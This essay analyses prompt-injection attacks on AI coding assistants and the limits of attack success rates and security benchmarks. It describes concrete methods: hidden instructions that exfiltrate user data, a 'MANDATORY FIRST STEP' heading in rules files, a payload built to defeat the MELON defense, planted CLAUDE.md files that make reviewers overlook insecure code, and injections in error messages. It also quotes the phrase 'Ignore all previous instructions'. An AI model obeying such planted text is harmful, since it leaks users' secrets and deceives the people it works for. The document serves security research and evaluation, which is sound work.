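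Vendors have sometimes handled such reports outside their security programmes. In October 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account, through a connection that Claude's sandbox permitted. Anthropic closed the report within about an hour, classing it as a model safety issue and therefore outside its programme for security flaws. Rehberger objected that the attack was a security matter because it involved an adversary, whereas safety concerns accidents. Five days later Anthropic told him that such data theft was in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake.

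Vendors have decent reasons to keep the two kinds of report apart. Any model will follow some planted instruction under some wording, so a vendor that accepted every successful wording as a separate vulnerability would never finish processing them and would have no patch to offer. The researchers worry that once a vendor reclassifies a report, it may get no CVE number, deadline or notice to users, even though a password was still stolen. Rehberger's case also shows that a reclassified report can involve a fault the vendor can fix. However easily the model was fooled, Anthropic controlled which addresses the sandbox could reach and whose account could receive the data.

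### Retesting a patch and retesting a model

After Anthropic or OpenAI repairs the plugin flaw, a tester can try to install a plugin whose code does not match its pin, and the new version of the assistant should refuse it. One run is enough for this input, because the same code comparing the same two identifiers will give the same result each time. To confirm that the refusal has the right cause, the tester can also read the new check or compare the behaviour of the old and new versions. The CVE record then lists the version that fixed the flaw.

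A clean retest still covers only the route that somebody demonstrated. Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub tool, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the one before. Each patch may well have passed its own retest. After Anthropic removed the assistant's ability to run shell commands, he got secrets out through file-reading commands that needed no approval. His final route passed the information through the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Anthropic issued several patches before it assigned the problem a number, CVE-2026-54316.

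A fix made by retraining the model is much harder to verify. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same file can lead to different actions on different runs. If an attack worked one time in fifty before the retraining, a single retest would miss it 49 times out of 50 even if the retraining had changed nothing. Many runs can show that the attack's success rate has probably fallen, which is useful, but this estimate doesn't confirm that the fix worked.

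Repeating the test does not fully solve the problem either, because the model may have learned to resist the exact sentences in the test but still be vulnerable to a paraphrase. No one can rule this out by inspecting the model for a corrected line, as they could with code. A developer can also patch the plugin check without changing the rest of the harness, but retraining changes the whole model. The retrained model may respond differently to files unrelated to the attack, so earlier test results no longer safely apply to it.

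This difference does not exactly match the division between model and harness, because some harnesses now contain models. Claude Code, for example, uses a classifier to review commands. As with retraining the main model, a vendor that improves this classifier can report a better rate but cannot show with one run that a particular attack no longer works.

Vendors can often avoid the difficulty by limiting what planted instructions can do. OpenAI stopped one Codex pass from writing instructions for the next by separating the two jobs, without having to make Codex immune to planted instructions. A tester can check that separation by trying to pass a file from one job to the other, whether or not the model follows planted instructions.

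## What an attack success rate measures

A vendor that retrains a model to resist planted instructions can show an improvement only by reporting how often attacks work before and after the retraining. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal.

An attack success rate depends on which attempts are counted. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyse a public contest in which people attacked 13 models. The contestants made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the models' replies, submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate can therefore be correctly reported as 3% of attempts or 13% of submissions.

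### What has to accompany the number

A rate describes one way of attacking one product in one configuration. It means little unless the testers also state:

- the attacker's goal, since an assistant may agree to send a harmless email but refuse to send a stranger the user's files
- the payloads, including where the attacker put them and whether they target this product in particular
- the number of attempts at each goal
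- the versions of the model and the harness
- the permissions, which strongly affected the results for Codex in the Trajectory Labs test
- the user's request, which affects the files that the assistant opens and runs
- the judging rule, meaning what counts as success

Judging rules can require more than a harmful action for an attack to count as a success. In 34 of the contest's 41 scenarios, the assistant's final message also had to hide the attack from the user. If the assistant openly reported the harmful action, the attack counted as a failure, although the victim would have suffered the same damage.

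### More than one attempt

An attacker who can try again has better odds than a single-attempt rate suggests. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% after 10 attempts, 64% after 50 and 98% after 200. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its product resists 98% of attacks, even though most attackers who try 50 times will get in.

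Real attempts are often not independent, partly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If two of 100 planted files always work and the other 98 never do, the average rate is 2%, but an attacker who tries every file fifty times still succeeds with only two of them. When an attacker only repeats the same attacks, applying the formula to the average rate gives an upper limit, and the true figure may be far lower.

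The US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. The paper describes an experiment in which testers tried to make an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the second figure would be practically 100%, so some attacks must have stayed difficult however often the testers repeated them. The tasks also varied greatly in severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average doesn't show that running a malicious script was both easy to achieve and very damaging.

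Repetition also achieves nothing if the model gives the same reply each time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports this fault in part of its own data, where a set of seemingly separate attempts turned out to be copies of one. It recommends routinely counting distinct replies. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) used a small open model and estimated the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at 99.6% in general and 93.6% for an attacker who resends a single prompt.

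Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure will do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so the formula will understate the danger.

### Forty runs without a success

A test in which every attack fails does not show that the success rate is zero. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. After n runs without a success, the upper end of the 95% interval is

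z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

If no attack succeeds in 40 runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the attack success rate is 3.84 / 43.84, or about 9%. If the true rate were that high, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. About 380 runs without a successful attack are needed to lower the upper end to 1%.

The 720 failed attacks on Claude models in the Trajectory Labs test put the upper end of the estimated attack success rate at 0.5% if all the runs were independent. But if the ten runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the upper end would be 5%. The right figure is presumably in between, and it applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

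*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strongly a test with no failures supports a claim of improvement. Suppose a vendor claims to have halved a failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is about 14 times as likely if the claim is true as if the rate is still 1%. If the claimed reduction is from 0.1% to 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely. A test of ordinary size can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

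### What the user asked for

Most tests vary the attack and pay little attention to the user. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attacker's goal fixed and varied the user's request. They took 20 real projects from GitHub, planted code that would send a system file to the attacker's server, and had Codex, running GPT-5.4, work on them.

The experiment combined four tasks, four styles of wording and three sets of standing instructions into 48 configurations. Each configuration covered all 20 projects with two versions of the payload, one in plain view and one in a separate helper script, for 40 runs per configuration and 1,920 in total. An attack counted as successful if a mock server received the file.

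| Task | Attack succeeded | Assistant warned the user | Task completed | Task completed and attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |

Attacks succeeded about five times as often when the user asked Codex to run the tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug. The planted code was in a test file in both cases, so the likely reason is that Codex ran that file less often while fixing bugs. The setup task is harder to compare because its planted code was in a build file. Zhu and colleagues suggest that assistants inspect build files but treat test files as something to run. When the assistant had read the poisoned file, the attack succeeded in 51% of test runs and 26% of setups.

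The wording of the request mattered less. Very terse requests lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, and Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations. They first suggest that a vague request makes the assistant explore more and so discover the planted code. Later they describe a case in which the assistant did less work and never reached the code. The second explanation fits better with the drop in task completion, from 62.3% to 54.7%, that terse requests also caused. I'd still be careful with the effect, because it was the only significant one among three comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues had chosen these request styles because they stood out in a preliminary experiment on part of the same benchmark.

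Explicit security rules made Codex warn the user more often but barely changed the attack success rate, which was 22.3% with the rules and 22.6% with no standing instructions. The warning often came too late to stop the code from running.

In these experiments, Codex could act without approval and reach the network, which it keeps off by default, so the percentages don't describe Codex as most people would install it. The payload was also working code, so a developer who ran the poisoned tests by hand would have lost the same file. The differences in success rate between tasks are more useful than the rates themselves. They reappeared in smaller experiments with OpenCode and Claude Code, where Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant.

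### Attacks that adapt

Zhu and colleagues wrote their payloads in advance, but an attacker whose payload fails can change it. CAISI measured the difference this makes using AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks with attacks built in. The strongest existing attack on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time.

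Setting tasks aside is good practice because it shows that the attack works beyond the examples used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other simulated environments, so a real attacker might not need to know the victim's exact setup.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In one of the adaptive attacks, a language model proposes payloads, the testers run and score them against the defended system, and the model rewrites the most promising ones. The researchers also trained attacking models by trial and error and held a contest with more than 500 people. They got past most of the defenses over 90% of the time.

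One defense, Spotlighting, uses markers to show the model which text to trust. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive attack.

A third defense, MELON, runs the assistant a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the same action appears in both runs, it probably came from planted text rather than the user. An attacker who knew this could write a payload that tells the model to ignore the planted instructions during the second run. Such attacks succeeded 95% of the time.

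Few attackers have these advantages. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defense, because they want to know whether a defense can be beaten, not how much effort it takes. Someone who plants text in a public project usually can't watch a stranger's assistant respond to it, but they can install the same assistant and try attacks until one works, so the assumption is less far-fetched for commercial products than it may sound.

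Later work confirms that fixed attacks are a poor guide. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with one fixed attack per task and then with up to 64 attempts that adapted to the agent's responses. The table below shows four of its seven results. The last column shows roughly the highest success rate that repeating the original attacks 64 times could achieve, calculated by applying the formula for repeated attempts to the fixed rate.

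| Model | Fixed attack | Up to 64 adaptive attempts | Ceiling for repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 32% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |

Kimi K2 looks safer than Sonnet 5 on fixed attacks but is far less safe under adaptive attack. The ceilings also help separate the effect of adapting from the effect of having more attempts. Extra attempts could account for the whole increase in attack success rate for Sonnet 5, but not for the other models, so against those models the attacker must have gained something by revising the payloads.

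The attack success rate also depends on the attacker's skill. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 AI agents that shared notes and made up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. When the attackers were weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all of the first 150 attempts in every scenario. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted all of the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%.

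The target was the same throughout, so a perfect score may only mean that the attacker was too weak. However, Google's protections outside the model were switched off, and a complete product might block the action. The attackers' goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, and a model might well resist harmful instructions better.

Adaptive attacks don't defeat every defense. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defense configurations, meant to make a model reveal secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

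### Why security needs a second number

An assistant that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. An incompetent assistant can also have a low rate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an attack can succeed only if the agent is able to carry out the attacker's task.

For this reason, Zhu and colleagues also report how often Codex completed the user's task while the attack failed. The tasks rank differently on this measure. Fixing a bug had the lowest attack success rate, but Codex fixed fewer than half the bugs, so setting up the project had the largest share of runs that were both safe and useful.

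The combined figure can't replace the separate ones because it counts leaking the file and leaving a bug unfixed as equally bad. Refusing to run the tests may also be the right decision in a poisoned project. To find out whether an assistant is too cautious, testers also have to measure how often it completes tasks in clean projects.

A completed task doesn't mean that the assistant was safe, either. *SecPO* (2026) presents a training method that cut the success of adaptive attacks about tenfold. In 75 of the 140 attacks that still succeeded in one evaluation, the assistant also completed the user's task. In one of these, the user wanted a Python environment repaired, and a README file falsely said that the tests also required a new program with weak cryptography. The model made the repair but also wrote and ran the program, which a user who checked only the repair would have missed.

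### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates often cannot support the comparisons people make with them. They write mainly about jailbreaks, but the reasoning also applies to prompt injection. A measured rate estimates a probability under a particular threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, the conditions and what counts as success. A comparison of two rates is sound if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each test measures its own probability accurately ("measurement validity").

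Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an incoherent comparison is an earlier study in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each harmful request and kept the most promising reply, while the established one had a single reply. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each try, at least one of 392 independent tries will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova's team also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

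Other counting rules make attacks look weaker. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a rule under which an attack counts as successful only if every attempt succeeds. An attack with a 50% chance per attempt would score 97% over five attempts if one success is enough, and 3% if all five must succeed.

Even when two studies count in the same way, their tests may not measure what they are supposed to. One study used ten requests to represent political activity forbidden by OpenAI's rules, and Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose fulfilment would clearly break them. The judge, which is often another language model, can also distort a comparison. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report

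TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that it recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose attacks on two assistants both succeed half the time. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first assistant, the judge reports 60%. With 76% and 16% on the second, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, yet the second assistant looks considerably safer. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

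Tests of coding assistants can avoid some of this trouble, because a program can check whether a mock server received the stolen file. Zhu and colleagues still needed a language model to judge whether the assistant had warned the user. When people checked 192 of its verdicts, they found three false positives and three missed warnings. These errors cancelled out in the total, but they might not for every assistant.

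None of this criticism affects the use of red teaming to show that an attack is possible.

Adaptive attacks make it harder to compare assistants fairly. Giving two assistants identical payloads leaves out the attacker's ability to tailor a payload to each of them. Testers who tailor payloads have to keep other things equal, including the goals, the user's requests, the number of attempts, the attacker's skill and what the attacker knows about each defense. Even then, the ranking may hold only for that attacker. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better than Gemini 3.8 Flash against the two weakest Gemini attackers and slightly worse against the two strongest, although with 100 scenarios such small differences could easily be chance.

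## Why no benchmark has become the standard

A company choosing between Codex and Claude Code would like a security score for each from the same test. A benchmark could provide this by fixing the attacks, the user's requests and the scoring rule in advance. To become the standard, it would have to stay stable long enough for people to compare results from different months, and its tasks would have to resemble what developers and attackers do. Independent testers would have to run it, and vendors should not be able to raise their scores just by training on its contents. Vendors and buyers would also have to use it, because scores that only researchers read wouldn't help companies choose a product.

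There are many candidates, but so far none has met all these conditions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks of agent safety, only two of them from 2023.

### What the main candidates test

AgentDojo, which CAISI used in its experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appears in much of the research on prompt injection. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 97 practical tasks, such as managing email, using an online bank and booking travel, with 629 security test cases. It records whether the attacker reached a goal and whether the assistant finished the user's task. The second score matters because one detector tested in *CommandSans* cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 35% to zero but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69% to 7%.

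RedCode is closer to programming. It has more than 4,000 cases that test whether an agent will run or write code known to be risky, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026). The 19 models in the original study refused risky operating-system commands more often than they refused subtly buggy code.

AIShellJack, by Liu and colleagues, plants instructions in a file of coding rules and opens the project in a real editor. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) covers assistants that run unattended on GitHub and review changes proposed by strangers.

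Two more attack studies appeared in autumn 2026. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls a running service that the victim's project depends on and hides instructions in the service's error messages. In *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a Python file in which only the names of variables and functions have changed. The attack uses no instructions; the new names alone make an assistant that completes the file more likely to introduce a particular security flaw.

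| Test | What the assistant meets | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Planted instructions in simulated office tools | It carries out the attacker's task |
| RedCode | Risky code | It runs or writes the code |
| AIShellJack | Planted instructions in a coding-rules file | It runs a command resembling the attacker's |
| GitInject | A malicious proposed change in a live GitHub project | It leaks a secret, for example, or its review misses the malicious change |
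| CARI | Instructions in error messages from a live service | It completes the attacker's action on the victim's side |
| NameTrap | Suggestive names in ordinary code | It writes code in which a scanner finds the intended flaw |

These tests measure different weaknesses, so there is no reason to expect them to rank products in the same order. Li and colleagues checked this for agent safety in general by running 12 models on four benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, prompt injection and misaligned goals, and a model can be good at refusing harmful requests but bad at ignoring planted text. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust any overall ranking of agent safety, but it doesn't show that two tests of prompt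 injection would disagree.

### AIShellJack in detail

Liu and colleagues took their attacks from Atomic Red Team, an open-source collection of commands that security teams run to check whether their monitoring would notice an intruder. Each command illustrates a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The Linux commands yielded 314 payloads covering 70 techniques.

The collection describes its commands in words such as "adversary" and "exfiltration", which might have made a model more likely to refuse them. Liu and colleagues replaced these words with neutral technical language, so an instruction to compress stolen documents became a request to compress the user's home folder. They placed each request under the heading "MANDATORY FIRST STEP" and said the request was for debugging.

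The researchers then inserted the payload into rules files, which are sets of coding conventions that developers often download and that the assistant treats as standing instructions. They took five rules files from a popular collection and found a matching GitHub project for each. A script opened each project, asked the assistant to refactor the code according to the rules, and logged every command for up to three minutes. They tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, both set to run commands without approval.

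When Cursor chose the model itself, between 66.9% and 84.1% of attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, Liu and colleagues also tested two named models in both editors:

| Editor and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
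| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper also gives 76.8% for Cursor with Gemini, but only the lower figure matches its breakdown of the failed attacks. With either figure, Gemini was the more vulnerable model in Cursor but the less vulnerable one in Copilot.

The scoring is lenient. An attack counted as successful if the assistant's command matched at least a fifth of the expected one, or if any part of the match went beyond routine setup such as creating a folder. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They agreed with the program 99.1% of the time about whether the assistant had started the malicious task, but only 89.6% of the successful attacks had run to completion. If that share holds for Cursor's automatic mode, counting only completed attacks would lower its attack success rate from 83.4% to about 75%.

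The average also depends on which payloads Atomic Red Team contains. In Cursor's automatic mode, 91% of attempts to explore the machine succeeded, compared with 56% of attempts to send data out. Only nine payloads were for sending data out, which many victims would fear most, while 113 were for evading security software. Some of the exploratory commands, such as listing the computer's environment variables, would be harmless in another setting.

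In a smaller experiment with 20 payloads in Cursor, between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded, depending on what the user asked for. Zhu and colleagues found that the task had a large effect on Codex, but their payloads were in files that the assistant ran only for some tasks, whereas an assistant may consult a rules file for any task. The wording of the payload mattered much more than the user's request. None of the 20 attacks worked without the "mandatory" heading, though 17 still worked without the debugging excuse.

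Liu and colleagues also tested whether blocking the terminal would help. They replaced the payloads with instructions to write the command into a program file, and in 88% of cases the file contained the malicious code. A developer who later ran the program would run that code without seeing an approval prompt for it.

Newer versions have since replaced both editors that Liu and colleagues tested, and Anthropic and Google have released several generations of models after Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest figures came from Cursor's automatic mode, which could choose among several models, so they can't be attributed to any one model. Each test was also run only once. The study is good evidence that simple attacks worked on widely used products in 2025, but its figures are not a sound basis for choosing an editor today.

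### Simulated and live tests

A benchmark made of simulated tools is attractive as a standard because it is easy to repeat, but GitInject shows what a simulation can leave out. For each run, Isbarov and colleagues create a temporary GitHub project with an AI reviewer based on the vendor's published setup, submit a malicious change as an outsider would, check what happened and delete the project. They tried 11 attacks on tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and at least one serious attack succeeded against each company's tool.

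The most effective attacks added an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md` to the proposed change, and the assistant loaded it as if the project's owner had written it. In one case, Claude read in the file that a separate security team handled certain comparisons, and it then did not flag an insecure check of security tokens that it had flagged without the file. Both attacks of this type worked on seven of nine models and failed on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

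Isbarov and colleagues then tested 69 attack routes in three simulation-based benchmarks. In live runs, 14 of the routes worked. AgentDojo missed 10 of those 14 and wrongly reported that 8 of the other 55 worked. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14, yet they agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did (80% against 74%) because most of the routes also failed in the live runs. In some of the missed attacks, the assistant reads an access token that GitHub's software has left in a configuration file. In the simulation that file is empty, so the attack appears to fail.

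Isbarov and colleagues point out that the three benchmarks weren't designed for this setting. A good AgentDojo score is therefore not evidence that a vendor's GitHub reviewer is safe. GitInject isn't a general replacement either, since its paper presents it as a way to reproduce particular attacks, not as an exhaustive benchmark.

Where the attacker puts the text can matter even more than whether the tools are real. Fu and colleagues tested the same payload on GPT-5.4-mini in three places. It worked 8.9% of the time in a static file, 35.6% in a log and 93.3% in an error message responding to the assistant's last action. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the same pattern, rising from 2.2% in the file to 97.8% in the error message. A benchmark that only puts malicious text in files could therefore give a very good score to an assistant that almost always obeys the same text in an error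 message.

NameTrap has a different problem, because assistants sometimes write insecure code without any attacker. Chang and colleagues kept only files for which the assistant had not written the targeted flaw in ten attempts, so the baseline was zero. But random renaming still produced the flaw in 6–20% of cases, depending on the assistant. Deliberately chosen names produced it in 23–56%, so the attack works, but part of its success rate may come from changing the file at all.

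### What vendors publish about their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI report prompt-injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. These tests often involve many more attempts than academic researchers can manage, and the vendors can repeat them before every release. However, the published figures do not replace a common benchmark.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports results separately for each setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

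Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports that the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Together, the two cards suggest that Claude became easier to attack between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but the difference could also come from improvements in Anthropic's attacks.

Digital Applied also reports 200 attempts per scenario, so the 0.41% could mean two things. It may be the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, which would be an excellent result. If it is instead the share of individual attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

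OpenAI has reported its prompt-injection results on different scales. The June card for GPT-5.6 Sol gave robustness scores of 0.910 for function calls and 1.000 for connectors, according to the security company NeuralTrust. An August update instead gave attack success rates, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* puts at about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. For GPT-6 Sol in October, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) again reports robustness, at 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. If robustness is the share of attacks that fail, 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. That looks like progress from 3.77%, provided OpenAI used the same attacks.

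TechRepublic notes that the August percentages are averages over OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. They don't predict the results of other tests either. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, did best of the three, with 2.94%, but when Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks from GitHub against five models, it was the only one that complied with any.

Kurakin and colleagues report yet another type of figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Their strongest attackers eventually succeeded in 34% of the scenarios.

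| Model | Test | Published result | What the figure alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% success | Whether it counts attempts or scenarios |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 97.13% robustness | How much of the test was coding, and how many tries the attacker had |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios | 34% of scenarios | The effect of Google's other protections, which were off |

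Nobody can rank the three models from these numbers. Gemini's attackers had up to 320 attempts and needed only one success per scenario, which may partly explain why its result looks far worse than the others. None of the figures measures a complete coding assistant with its usual permissions.

### Changing products and different harnesses

One reason there is no standard is that scores go out of date quickly. OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 in June and August 2026, followed by the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. It also added the newest models to Codex, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic released models at a similar pace, and by 11 November Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was reviewing the card for a model two releases after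 Fable 5. An academic group that spends half a year on a careful test will usually publish results for models that many users have already stopped using.

But a benchmark can still work when products change, because testers can repeat the same test on every release. AIShellJack and GitInject both run automatically and could be used this way. New features are a harder problem because they create new places to hide an attack. Isbarov and colleagues expect their own list of attacks to become outdated for this reason. A benchmark needs updates to keep representing the products, but if it changes often, testers can't compare this year's score with last year's.

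Differences between harnesses also make it harder to establish a standard benchmark. Chang and colleagues ran six coding assistants with the same Qwen model, and their attack's success rate ranged from 22.5% to 56.0%. The ranking of the assistants also depended on the flaw. Claude Code wrote weak cryptography in 70% of cases and Codex never did, but Codex wrote cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, in 30% of cases and Claude Code never did. The samples were small, and few people use either product with a Qwen model, but the experiment shows how much the harness can affect the results.

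Even the same assistant can behave differently on different platforms. Isbarov and colleagues had Claude Code review a proposed change whose description contained an instruction to leak an access token. The attack failed in all five runs on GitHub and all five on GitLab, but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. They suspect, but did not confirm, that the Hugging Face version gives such descriptions the same authority as the owner's instructions.

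These differences are arguably a reason to have a standard, since buyers need to know about them. Testers can ignore how a product works inside and check only whether a secret reached the attacker's server. But someone still has to choose the settings, the platform and where the payload goes, and each choice will favour some products. Testing every model in one plain harness avoids these choices, but the results may not carry over to real products. Fu and colleagues' attacks succeeded 94.8% of the time in a simple research harness, 61.3% in Codex and 58.7% in Claude Code.

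### Payloads that go stale or cannot be published

Once a benchmark is public, a vendor can train its model to resist the listed payloads without making it safer in general. AIShellJack would be easy to train against, because a model that learned to treat one heading as suspect might resist most of the 314 attacks. Das and colleagues make a similar complaint about tests that rely on stock phrases such as "Ignore all previous instructions".

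The evidence that vendors have done this is indirect. Fu and colleagues found that Codex and Claude Code resisted several payloads that named sensitive commands or files, but often followed the same request when it was worded like routine maintenance advice. This could mean that the models had learned what typical attacks look like, or that they are sensibly more careful with obviously dangerous commands.

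Keeping the payloads secret would help, but outsiders could no longer check whether the test was realistic or its scoring fair. Because most frontier models run on their developers' own servers, testers would also have to send the secret payloads to the company under test every time they used them. Generating new payloads for each round avoids both problems but makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

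Realistic attacks can also harm people once they are public. Liu and colleagues released their framework but withheld payloads that someone could use directly. Isbarov and colleagues reported their 11 attacks to the affected companies and published them all after the agreed waiting period. This shows that researchers can share realistic attacks responsibly, but the companies had time to respond before publication, so the attacks may no longer work on the products that later testers want to compare. Waiting protects users much less if the weakness is in a model's general behaviour and has no patch, and criminals may still be able to use the published text.

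### Cost, incentives and scattered research

AIShellJack's 2,826 tests took up to three minutes each. If Liu and colleagues had allowed the attacker 200 attempts with each payload, testing a single product in one configuration would have taken 62,800 runs, or up to 131 days on one computer. GitInject sets up a new project for every run and runs each attack five times. It calculates that an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate of 43%.

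Many computers can share the work of testing, and Anthropic already makes 200 attempts per scenario, so cost is a weak explanation for the lack of a standard among vendors. Cost explains much better why university researchers, the people one would want to run an independent test, use small samples.

Vendors also have little to gain from a common score, and few would pay to publish a test they expect to lose. A company that designs its own test decides what the test includes, and no competitor appears next to it in the results. The comparison by Trajectory Labs included products from two companies, but Anthropic commissioned it and Anthropic's models came out best.

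Some of this has an innocent explanation, because once a model scores 0% or 1.000, the test can no longer measure improvement and the vendor needs a harder one. Anthropic used a new benchmark for part of its evidence that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Vendors also sometimes use outside tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, while its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of two other Claude models. If buyers insisted on a particular outside benchmark, vendors would probably run it, so the incentive problem looks easier to fix than the problem of training on public payloads.

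Researchers have not agreed on a common test either. Rashidi sorted 39 papers on sandboxes, permissions and related protections into 17 categories and found that papers in different categories rarely cite one another. Researchers almost never use a shared benchmark to compare proposals for isolating an assistant with proposals for restricting its permissions. One study showed that 69–99% of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands could be bypassed in some way, depending on the type. None of the papers on isolation then tested its own defense against such attacks.

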